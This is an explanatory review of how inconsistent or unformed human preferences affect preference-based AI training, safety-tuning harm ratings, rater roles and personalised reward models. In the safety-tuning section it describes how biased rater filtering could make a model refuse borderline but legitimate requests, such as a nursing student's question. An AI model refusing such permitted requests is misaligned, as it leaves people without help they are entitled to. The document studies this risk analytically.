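Defenders of preference-based training can reply that it does not require people to answer the same way every time. The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random part that changes from one choice to the next. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the model represents as a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, between the options' fixed values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible, and is often right when the person weighs legitimate considerations differently each time.

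The reply works if raters meet roughly the same mix of contexts as the people who will use the system. The city resident who supported a car ban 82% of the time did so only 58% of the time after a question about deliveries. A reward model can learn either figure as a weak preference, with a reward gap of about 1.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. But if every rater had first answered the question about deliveries, the model would learn the smaller gap and the data would not show why. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a random utility model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that vary with wording and order.

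Even guesses are easier to correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels, below one half, has been flipped at random. Writing $L$ for the usual loss on the recorded choice and $L'$ for the loss if the choice had gone the other way, they train on

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss that the unflipped labels would have given. In the coin-tossing example, where 40% of people guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and the correction turns A's 74% back into $(0.74-0.2)/0.6$, or 90%. The drawback is a larger error in the trained model, by a factor of up to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in their guarantee. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many to compensate.

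The same correction can increase the error if the guesses follow a cue. With 70% of raters drawn to the longer answer, A wins 41% of comparisons. A developer who knew that 70% were guessing, but assumed they chose at random, would set $\varepsilon$ to 0.35 and "correct" the 41% to 20%. The gap in favour of the wrong answer would grow from 0.36 to 1.39.

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate differ from pair to pair, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes on some comparisons than others. Their method estimates the rate from features such as the answers' average length and the difference between their lengths. Where the estimate is 50%, the pair has no effect on training, which is right for a random label. But because the features are the same whichever answer is longer, the method can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favour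 the longer answer. It also assumes that every pair had a true label before any error, and there may have been none if the rater constructed the preference during the task.

Ferrara and colleagues do model the direction of a bias. They give each rater $k$ a parameter $\theta_k$ for how much that rater favours some feature, such as length. If A has the feature and B doesn't, rater $k$ chooses A with probability

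$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k\big)$$

With enough overlap between raters, a developer can estimate from their choices how biased each rater is compared with the others, but not how biased they are as a group. This is because adding 1 to the score of every long answer and subtracting 1 from every $\theta_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If long answers win 73% of the time, they may be better, or they may be equally good and judged by people who like length, and the developer has to decide which to assume.

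By default, Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. With the simulated raters, it removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. With the real raters in MultiPref, it removed about half of the extra length.

The developer also has to know which feature to name. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several related cues, so correcting for one can redirect training towards another. Ferrara and colleagues saw this when they tried an older length-penalty method at its published strength. Answers shrank to less than half the length of the starting model's, and the share with formatting such as headings and lists rose above the level under ordinary DPO.

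## How is safety tuning affected?

Safety tuning uses people's ratings of harm to train a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. Many of the requests that people disagree about are close to the line between the two, so a small change in the ratings can change the response every user gets.

### From harm ratings to refusals

Developers can use harm ratings to train the model itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an Anthropic project in which raters tried to provoke harmful answers, compared them two at a time and chose the more harmful one. Training then treated the other answer as the preferred one. If one of the two is a refusal, raters will usually judge it less harmful, so the reward model learns to score refusals highly for requests of that kind.

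A narrow majority can be enough because training can turn a small reward gap into a near-certain choice, as in the earlier length-cue example.

Helpfulness ratings tend to discourage refusals, since a bare refusal rarely helps anyone. Some projects collect helpfulness and harm ratings separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, instructed raters to ignore safety when scoring helpfulness and to give 0 to any response that lacked depth. Under these instructions, only the harm ratings favour refusing.

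Developers also use harm ratings for guardrails, separate models that block requests that look harmful. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms around prompts instead of answers partly because developers typically apply guardrails to prompts. Many guardrails need a yes-or-no verdict for each prompt, and developers often get it from very few people. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of image generators, safety evaluations often have only three to five ratings per item.

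Suppose five raters score a prompt's harmfulness as 20, 45, 52, 55 and 60 out of 100, and scores above 50 count as harmful. The majority verdict is "harmful", but the average is about 46, which makes the prompt acceptable. If the third rater had given 49, the majority verdict would also have been "acceptable".

### Why harm judgments are easy to shift

To rate how harmful a prompt was, PluriHarms participants had to imagine a helpful and accurate answer, the person who had asked for it and what that person might do next. The scale ran from 0, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example, to 100, with a request for help with child trafficking. Participants rated everything else using their own values and judgment.

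They had no trouble with clear cases. The three plainly harmful prompts that Li and colleagues included averaged 92, and the three plainly harmless ones averaged 7. But Li and colleagues took 64% of the main set from the middle three of their 11 severity levels, because they wanted cases on which people disagree.

Most people don't know enough about reactors to judge whether an answer about boron levels would help a saboteur. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that ratings made without the expertise to assess the danger may be non-attitudes.

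Other cases involve several criteria. One of the most divisive prompts for raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The question may seem routine to a rater who pictures a nursing student and dangerous to one who pictures a distressed teenager. When a rater cares about both possibilities, their answer can depend on which comes to mind.

In Li and colleagues' statistical model of the ratings, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation. Child harm, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings after controlling for the other features. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits alone explained only about 2%. The remaining variation could include firm personal views that the questionnaires missed, as well as passing considerations.

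Emotive wording is a third influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it may have contributed to the gap between the two reactor prompts, because ignoring alarms can sound worse than suppressing shutdown mechanisms. They also asked 15 people to rate two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but the change was statistically significant for only one pair. They also report that only about 13% of participants moved by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. The survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

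### Stricter raters and flipped verdicts

To find out whether inconsistency affects the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used the ratio described earlier, which divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the average variance of equally large random groups of that rater's scores. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, with at least five rated prompts in the theme, the inconsistency ratio is

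$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\{r_{a,i} : i \in t\}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

Here $r_{a,i}$ is the rater's score for prompt $i$. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak, absent or unstable ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median for inconsistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher, and the correlation between raters' inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdicts more permissive, rather than adding random error that cancels out. They report that removing the high-inconsistency raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

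Both figures overstate the effect of removing those raters. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% also appears to combine the effects of two different filters. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with a cut-off of 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). These percentages add up to almost exactly the published figure. Dropping the less consistent raters therefore seems to change about one verdict in nine.

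Changing one in nine verdicts would still be serious for a safety system, but some of those changes could be due to chance. If 55% of a large pool rate a prompt above 50, a panel of five drawn from it will call the prompt harmful 59% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 48% of the time. Repeating the draw reduces this problem but doesn't remove the effect of having only half as many raters to draw from. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half of the raters at random. Verdicts would probably also change less often for ordinary requests, which include fewer borderline cases than PluriHarms.

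### What the inconsistency ratio measures

A deeper problem is that the ratio penalises attentive raters who score mild and severe prompts on the same theme differently. The table shows three imaginary raters who each score five privacy prompts and five weapons prompts, with each set ordered from mild to severe.

| How the rater judges | Privacy scores | Weapons scores | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
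| By severity | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |
| By topic | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 |
| By guessing | Random | Random | 1 on average |

The rater who separates mild from severe requests looks slightly less consistent than someone guessing, while the one who gives every weapons question a 90, whether it concerns museum opening hours or bomb-making, looks perfectly consistent. A rater who gave nearly the same high score to every prompt in the dataset would not get a low ratio, because their scores would vary as little within random groups as within themes. The ratio is low for raters who score a whole topic alike but score other topics differently.

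Strictness can also lower the ratio. Suppose two raters both give five everyday questions a score of 0. For five weapons prompts, the lenient rater gives 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and the strict rater gives 50, 65, 80, 95 and 100. Their average scores across all ten prompts are 25 and 39, respectively. They rank the prompts identically, but the ratio for weapons is 0.60 for the lenient rater and 0.23 for the strict one. The strict rater's ratio is lower because the wider gap between the everyday questions and the weapons prompts increases the variance of the random groups, and because the top of the scale compresses the strict rater's weapons scores.

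The negative correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings could therefore come partly from the arithmetic. Some of the high-ratio raters may still have been guessing, and guesses tend to average near the middle of the scale. The six clear-cut prompts offer a rough test, because guessers should score the harmful ones too low and the harmless ones too high, whereas lenient but attentive raters should get the harmless ones right.

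### Would filtering remove noise or discernment?

Repeated prompts would give a better answer than the ratio. If a rater scores the same $n$ prompts on two occasions, a developer can estimate the variance due to their instability as

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{i,1}-r_{i,2}\big)^2$$

Suppose the rater who judges by severity returns a month later and gives the privacy prompts 15, 25, 50, 75 and 90. The estimate is 7.5, less than 1% of the original scores' variance of 1,000. Nearly all of the variation that raised this rater's ratio therefore came from distinctions they made both times. For a rater who was guessing, the estimate would on average equal the whole variance.

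This check is especially useful for harm, because a rater who disagrees with others is not necessarily mistaken. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that people may reasonably disagree about a subjective label such as hate speech, but each of them can still be expected to agree with their own earlier judgment. The paper says that no previous hate speech project was known to have used such a check.

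Repeating the ratings doesn't detect poor discernment, however, because a rater who gives every weapons prompt 90 will do so again next month. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) proposes measuring whether a rater's scores respond to severity by comparing them with a reference verdict. That verdict can come from trained raters who follow detailed guidelines or from the other members of the crowd.

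Their measure combines two requirements. Items a rater scores higher should be more likely to be violations according to the reference, and the rater should score violations higher than acceptable items. If only the two most severe weapons prompts are violations under the guidelines, the rater who judges by severity meets both requirements. The rater who gives all five prompts a 90 meets neither in any useful sense, because identical scores don't help to identify the violations.

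A rater with a settled but unusual view of harm may look unresponsive if the reference comes from a majority who disagree. Mishra and colleagues accept that their measure has to be interpreted in light of the chosen reference. Combined with repeated prompts, the measure could still distinguish a rater who guesses from one who consistently applies a different standard.

PluriHarms contains some evidence that its raters were not just guessing. When Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With the whole group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. A person's ratings therefore helped predict how they would rate new prompts, though perhaps only because some people habitually use the high or low end of the scale.

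Without repeated prompts, a developer who filtered by the inconsistency ratio could remove guesses, careful distinctions or leniency, and would not know how much of each. If the filter removed mainly lenient raters, borderline requests would be rated as more harmful and the model would refuse more of them, including the nursing student's question. Mishra and colleagues warn that biases in how people use a scale can persist through training and cause needless refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

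Changing the pool of raters also changes whose views count. In simulations with different groups of raters, *Whose View of Safety?* found that women flagged more images as harmful than men for every type of violation. South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that the other raters had marked safe. A filter that selected for strictness could shift verdicts in a similar way, even if it ignored raters' backgrounds.

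### Does a safety rater need a genuine preference?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a safety rating should express the rater's own stable view. Coyne's three roles cast doubt on this. Suppose a rater is asked whether a chatbot should answer the question about objects used in self-harm. They have never thought about it before, so they picture a distressed teenager and decide within seconds that the chatbot should refuse.

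If the rater's job is to decide as the designers would, it doesn't matter that the rater had no prior view. Suppose the company's policy allows general information about self-harm but not details that would help someone do it. If the sympathetic image of the teenager leads the rater to misapply the policy, the designers can correct the label.

OpenAI largely took this approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers tested whether candidate raters' labels for sensitive content matched their own. Coyne reports a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. This is a sensible check for the role, and much better than testing whether raters stick to their own opinions.

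A rater's judgement may instead give the developer evidence about whether the answer would cause harm. Someone who has treated patients who self-harm can draw on that experience, even if they have never considered this exact question. If a rater has no relevant knowledge, a view they form in a few seconds is weak evidence.

Combining many weak judgments can still produce a reliable verdict if the raters' errors are independent, but not if the same alarming wording sways most of them.

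If the developer wants to learn what a community believes, raters need to represent that community but don't need expertise. Their on-the-spot answers may accurately predict how other people would react to the same wording, without showing what the community would think after learning more. Coyne recommends keeping the share of people on each side in this case, because a majority verdict hides the disagreement the developer wanted to measure.

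**Exercising authority.** In the third role, Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature, whose decision the developer has reason to follow even while disagreeing with it. A single rater has no such authority. For a group to have it, the group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decision.

Unstable answers are most troubling when they decide what a model refuses. Suppose 60% of a group vote that the model should refuse a request when the question mentions self-harm first, but only 40% do when it mentions academic research first. Whoever chose the wording has effectively decided the policy, yet the developer can still present it as the public's choice. Coyne similarly warns that a company can claim to follow its raters while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility for harm for which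 it alone is responsible.

But a group's decision can have legitimate authority even if its members hadn't made up their minds beforehand. Jurors, for example, are supposed to reach a verdict only after hearing the case. Similarly, a group could have good reason to form a new view after hearing from clinicians, researchers and people who had self-harmed. Its decision would lose much of its legitimacy, though, if an equally fair description of the case would have reversed it.

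The roles also call for different responses to disagreement. A developer can drop raters who misapply company policy, but dropping people from a representative group because they disagree with the designers or with one another defeats the group's purpose. Under the authority role, even a good consistency test would need to be used carefully, since excluding everyone who is undecided could leave a group that no longer represents the public.

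Developers often leave raters' role unclear. Coyne points out that OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard of harm to use. One rater may then apply the company's view, another their own and a third their neighbours', so their disagreement may not reflect different preferences. Anthropic let its raters interpret harmlessness for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them. Coyne argues that these discussions partly replaced the raters' independent judgment with the researchers'.

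Coyne recommends splitting broad qualities such as harmlessness into separate questions and choosing a role for the people who answer each one. For the self-harm request, clinicians could judge how much an answer would increase the risk, while a representative group could decide how much risk justifies withholding information from everyone else. Company-trained raters could then apply the resulting policy to new requests. Only the representative group would need to give its own views, and its members would need time and information to form them.

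## How is personalisation affected?

An assistant can learn about its user when the user compares answers, writes instructions such as "keep it short", or just talks to the assistant, which stores whatever seems useful for later conversations. Each method uses something the user once said or chose as a guide to what they will want next time.

### Learning a score for each user

Most research on personalised reward models starts from comparisons. An early example is variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, designed for cases where a shared reward model averages over users with opposite tastes. One part of the system, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and turns them into a vector $z$, a list of numbers that stands for that user's tastes. The reward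 model takes this vector as an extra input:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big)$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make each user's recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a common distribution, so a user's vector ends up far from the others only if their choices support it. After training, a few comparisons are enough to give a new user a vector, and a language model that takes the vector as input can tailor its answers to that user.

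Poddar and colleagues say they are less concerned with inconsistent users than with users whose preferences differ but may all be rational. In their main example, some people want detailed answers and others want concise ones. They assume each person would want the same thing next week.

The system can also learn to ignore the vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests for this by reversing every choice a user made, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. If the encoder gives both users the same vector, the vector contains no information about taste. With four types of simulated user, the encoder did this at every setting tested. Variational preference learning then predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, no better than a shared reward model (57.1%). Kim and Kim partly blame noisy and ambiguous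 feedback.

One remedy trains the encoder to give mirrored vectors to users who make opposite choices, which raised accuracy to 61.6%. But the training encourages mirrored vectors even if a user made every choice by tossing a coin, so a distinctive vector doesn't prove that the user has distinctive tastes.

Another approach gives each user a personal blend of a few shared scores:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

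One shared score $r_k$ might favour brevity and another might favour detail, so the system only has to learn the weights $w_{u,k}$ for a new user $u$. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. It also supplements a user's few comparisons by predicting which other answers that user would like, and trains on its most confident predictions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead uses *meta reward modeling*, which looks for a starting model that can adapt to a new user from a few examples.

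The table shows how often PerSPL and a shared reward model predicted users' choices in comparisons held back from training. Both had trained on other comparisons from the same users.

| Users | Comparisons per user | Shared reward model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 45 | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| People comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% |

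The gain was smallest for the Chatbot Arena visitors, who most resemble ordinary users, and that result rests on only 19 people.

A system can also become more accurate by getting better at predicting what everyone likes, without learning individual tastes. In another dataset, the researchers flipped labels at random and compared PerSPL with a rival personalised method. PerSPL's lead was largest, at 6.7 points, when they had flipped half the labels. At that rate, the labels contained no information about anyone's preferences, so the lead must have come from something else.

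A more direct test is to give users each other's vectors or weights. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) did this with several personalised reward models, and the quality of the answers they selected changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models apparently made almost no use of what they had learned about individuals. But the test covered only one family of datasets and measured quality by word overlap with a reference text, which could miss differences in tone that a user would notice.

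### Written profiles

A system can also describe the user in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) infers a persona from a user's comparisons and uses it to guide the reward model. The user can read and correct a written description, which nobody can do with a vector.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) describes profiles built from posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model listed the interests and traits that each post suggested, removed duplicates and contradictions, and summarised the rest as a short biography. The researchers generated training data from these profiles and fine-tuned five models on it. In 13 of 15 comparisons, these models predicted people's likes and dislikes in films, books and news better than models trained on invented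 profiles.

However, the profiles did not help predict preferences in PRISM. The researchers blame PRISM's format, which forced them to compress each biography into fixed categories. Removing contradictions also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who praises long novels in one post and complains about them in another may have no settled taste in novels, and a profile without contradictions hides this.

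### Why one user's errors don't cancel

Suppose people rate how much they like long answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Their lasting tastes differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and any single rating strays from the person's lasting taste with a standard deviation of 20 points. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, which here is $100/(100+400)$, or 0.2.

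A developer who wants the average taste can ask 1,000 people once each, and the result will typically be off by only 0.7 points. A personal assistant has to rely on one user, and the average of five answers from that user will typically be off by 8.9 points, almost as much as users typically differ from the average taste.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $\rho_n$ of an average of $n$ answers when a single answer has reliability $\rho$:

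$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If a single answer has a reliability of 0.2, five answers together have a reliability of 0.56 and ten have 0.71. If tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, a system comparing two random users would correctly identify which one likes long responses more about 77% of the time with five answers from each, and about 82% of the time with ten. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 36 answers about length alone, and the assistant would still have no information about the user's taste in tone or format.

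The formula assumes that each user has a lasting preference and that their answers vary independently around it. If a user has no preference, their average answer will still settle as answers accumulate, either at the middle of the scale or wherever they habitually leave the slider. The system will then treat that average as a real preference, with more confidence as it collects more answers.

Answers from a single session are also unlikely to be independent. A user in a hurry may prefer short responses all afternoon. Suppose half of the apparent differences in taste between users come from passing influences like this that last a whole session. Ten answers from one session would still seem to have a reliability of 0.71, but their average would correlate at only 0.36 with the average of ten answers from another day. The correlation could not rise above 0.5, however many answers each session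 contained. Ten answers spread over several weeks would be much more informative than ten in a row.

### Different tastes, different readings or no view

Suppose Maya and Tom both tell a chatbot they failed an exam. It sends both the same long, comforting reply and asks how helpful it was. Maya rates the reply 85 and Tom rates it 40.

Maya may simply like comfort more than Tom does. If so, the chatbot should be warmer with her. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that personalisation may be appropriate when disagreement reflects real differences in values.

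Alternatively, Maya and Tom may have liked the reply equally but understood the question differently. Tom may have taken "helpful" to mean "useful for passing next time" and marked the reply down because it contained no study advice. A personalised model could learn that Tom dislikes warmth and give him colder replies. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases. The developer could ask about comfort and practical advice separately, and personalise only if Maya and Tom still disagree.

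It is also possible that neither of them has a view, and that they would have given different scores on another day. The chatbot should then treat them both in the way that suits most people. If Tom doesn't mind which tone he gets, a wrong guess about tone does him little harm. It could do more harm if the system applies the guess to other subjects, for example by withholding encouragement when he is ill. A wrong guess is also more harmful if it concerns something whose consequences he hasn't considered, such as whether the chatbot should mention a medicine's side effects.

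Further questions can distinguish these explanations when one pair of scores can't. If the gap disappears when the chatbot asks again a month later, at least one of the two people was probably guessing. If it disappears when the chatbot asks specifically about comfort, they had understood "helpful" differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check that people have stable preferences before fitting a reward model to each person. It is not known how many users would pass this check, and the high rates of inconsistency in PRISM are too weak as evidence to settle the question.

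### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Participants asked for truthfulness most often (49%), and no other value reached 25%.

When people who asked for truthfulness explained what they meant, they partly disagreed. Some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert sources, and a few wanted facts that they thought political correctness suppressed. A single reward for truthfulness could not satisfy all of them. But most people who asked for truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", so it is unclear how many have a definite view of what counts as true.

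People disagreed more openly about whether AI should seem human. Of the 15% who raised the subject, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. One setting can't suit both someone who wants a virtual friend and someone who finds the idea creepy, which seems to favour personalisation. However, Kirk reports in the 2024 talk *Putting the H Back in RLHF* that what people say they want from the social side of AI often conflicts with what their behaviour suggests.

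About 12% of respondents asked for some form of customisation, and 1% explicitly rejected personalisation. The 12% includes people who only wanted different behaviour in different situations, such as professional work and storytelling, which the question had given as examples, so it doesn't measure demand for a personal assistant. The figure also depends partly on how the two people who coded the replies interpreted "customisation", since they disagreed about what counted.

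Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the replies, which averaged 40 words, "top of mind". Recent news or a bad experience with a chatbot may have influenced them, and people may have left out things they take for granted. The researchers warn that differences between groups, such as women's more frequent requests for friendliness, might disappear if they asked people about each value directly.

Many of the wishes in the replies are conditional. People wrote that a system should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", or should avoid aggressive language except on request. A profile that recorded only "dislikes human-like AI" would leave out the condition.

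### Stored preferences in the wrong place

Memory systems often turn conditional preferences into general ones. Someone cooking for a vegetarian friend may say they'd prefer recipes without meat. If the assistant stores this as a fact about the user, it may keep suggesting meatless recipes long after that meal.

Even a genuine preference can cause problems when it is irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that finds the stored preference may recommend fast tracks.

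Feng and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are using 953 pairs of a request and a stored preference. For each pair, the model had to choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside more general suggestions or let it determine the reply. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. The four models did so 6% to 38% of the time, although their instructions told them to consider whether the preference applied. Choosing at random would have scored 33%. When several preferences were stored at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%.

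Feng and colleagues traced some of the errors to a tendency to reuse words and styles from earlier in the text. In one case, the user wanted a gift for a cat, but stored preferences about lively reunions pushed the model towards party ideas. The researchers also argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1 at 28%, yet the smallest model had the lowest score. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current assistants may do better.

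Feng and colleagues' remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have worded the request under each interpretation. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have said so, so a request that doesn't mention it suggests that the stored preference doesn't apply. They report that this resolved about 80% of the failures they had collected from a large commercial assistant, but the improvement over existing methods is smaller. On the strictest measure, the new method handled 73% of these cases correctly, compared with 48% for a plain prompt.

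This method helps an assistant decide when a preference is relevant, but it assumes the user holds that preference. To judge whether they do, the assistant would need to know when and why they expressed it, and whether they did so more than once.

### Predicting preferences from personality

If single answers are unreliable, a system could look for a pattern across many of them. Someone who avoids small talk and finds parties tiring will probably not want to go to a rooftop mixer, even if they once mentioned one. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personality traits can help a language model make such predictions. It used the Big Five, a standard set of traits that includes extraversion and openness to new experience.

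The model answered 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what a user would prefer. Without any information about the user, it was right 46% of the time. Given five of the user's preferences on other subjects, reflecting a mixture of traits, it was right 67.5% of the time. When all five reflected the trait that mattered for the question, accuracy rose to 82.5%. Adding two preferences that didn't match the trait lowered it to 73%.

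These results come from artificial users with synthetic preferences. Zhao and colleagues used trait labels to select the five preferences that matched each question, which revealed part of the answer. A real assistant would not have these labels. On a dataset the researchers built themselves, a small model answered correctly 30% of the time when an ordinary topic search selected the preferences. Training the search to find preferences that reflected the same trait raised this to 43%. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

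The test measures whether a model can recognise a pattern that someone has put into the data, not whether real people's preferences follow their traits closely enough to be useful. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that real preferences do follow traits. They gave 15 people questions that matched their strongest traits, and the participants approved of the intended option 91% of the time. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and the link between traits and preferences may not extend to other kinds of judgment. In PluriHarms, for instance, raters' traits hardly helped to explain their harm ratings.

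### Are everyday tastes stable enough?

The case for personalisation is strongest for tone, length and format. People who use an assistant every day know its answers well and soon find out whether a long one was worth reading. They can judge tone, length and format separately and see differences in each at a glance. Both sides of the debate over constructed preferences would expect people's stated preferences to be fairly stable under these conditions.

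The Reddit summaries provide some evidence that raters have consistent individual tastes. Raters' earlier choices helped to predict their later ones, which could not have happened if they had chosen at random, and PerSPL's advantage over a shared model was larger on these summaries than on Chatbot Arena. But some of that advantage may come from learning the raters' common taste more efficiently. None of these studies asked the same users about the same answers again weeks later, so it is plausible but unproven that individual tastes last.

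Users can also correct a system as they go. Someone who wanted paragraphs but got bullet points can say so, and loses only a few seconds to the mistake. *T-POP* (2025) describes a system that learns from a user's choices during use. In simulations, its performance fell sharply only when more than half of the choices were randomly flipped. Early errors did more damage than later ones. This is a drawback because people make their first choices before they have had time to find out what they like. A developer could reduce the problem by giving early choices less weight.

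Correction works only if the user notices a problem. Users can easily tell when a reply is too long, but they often miss a false statement or the absence of a counter-argument. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12 replies, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. An assistant that learned from those choices would become less accurate for people who may well have asked for the truth. Users may also stop correcting an assistant because they are used to it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it has learned their preferences. A few ratings may be enough to justify using bullet points, but an assistant should have much better evidence before it leaves out warnings or opposing views.

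## Can better questions fix the problem?

Raters often have to pick one of two AI answers even when they see no difference between them or can't follow either. The simplest remedy is to add a button that lets raters say so.

### Letting people say "don't know"

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested a "don't know" option on 4,810 Americans from an online panel. Participants gave their views on eight political issues, such as abortion and the minimum wage. A randomly chosen half had the option, and they declined to give an opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip any question, but did so in only 10 of 19,240 cases. A developer who lets raters skip items therefore can't take a low skip rate as a sign that the raters have views on those items.

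A question about keeping the federal estate tax, which falls on large inheritances, drew the most "don't know" answers, at 38.5%. Participants later saw the question again with the options reversed. One participant, who no longer had the "don't know" option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

Among people who gave an opinion, offering a "don't know" option shifted the balance between support and opposition by only about one percentage point on average. The shift was larger among people who knew little about politics. About half of this group favoured keeping the estate tax when they had to choose, compared with 39% when they could say "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien attribute such shifts to random answers. But if half the group had guessed at random, that would have raised the share only from 39% to about 45%, so the forced answers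 may have leaned towards keeping the tax.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues warned in 2002 that offering a "no opinion" option can invite low effort. People who find a question tiring tend to settle for any acceptable answer, and "no opinion" is the easiest one. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* reports nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose the option, and leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. A tired rater could likewise press "cannot judge" whenever a comparison needs careful reading.

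Elkjær and Wlezien reply that people who had the option were more confident in the opinions they gave, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This fits their view that the option removes people without a real opinion. However, average confidence would also rise if people with weak but real opinions chose the option because it was easier than answering.

A developer could test whether a "cannot judge" button discards information by asking some of the raters who pressed it to choose anyway, then showing them the same pair weeks later. If they repeat their choices much more than half the time, they had some basis for choosing, which the button would have discarded. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering the button without penalising raters for using it, and tracking how often they do, because a high rate may point to an ambiguous item or unclear criteria.

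### What a tie means

A rater who calls two answers equally good may have a firm view. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30–40% of comparisons ended in a draw. Draws were more common when the question was very easy or had an objective answer, but how close the two models' overall ratings were made little difference. If both models name the capital of France correctly, the rater is right to call a draw, but that draw gives little evidence about which model is better.

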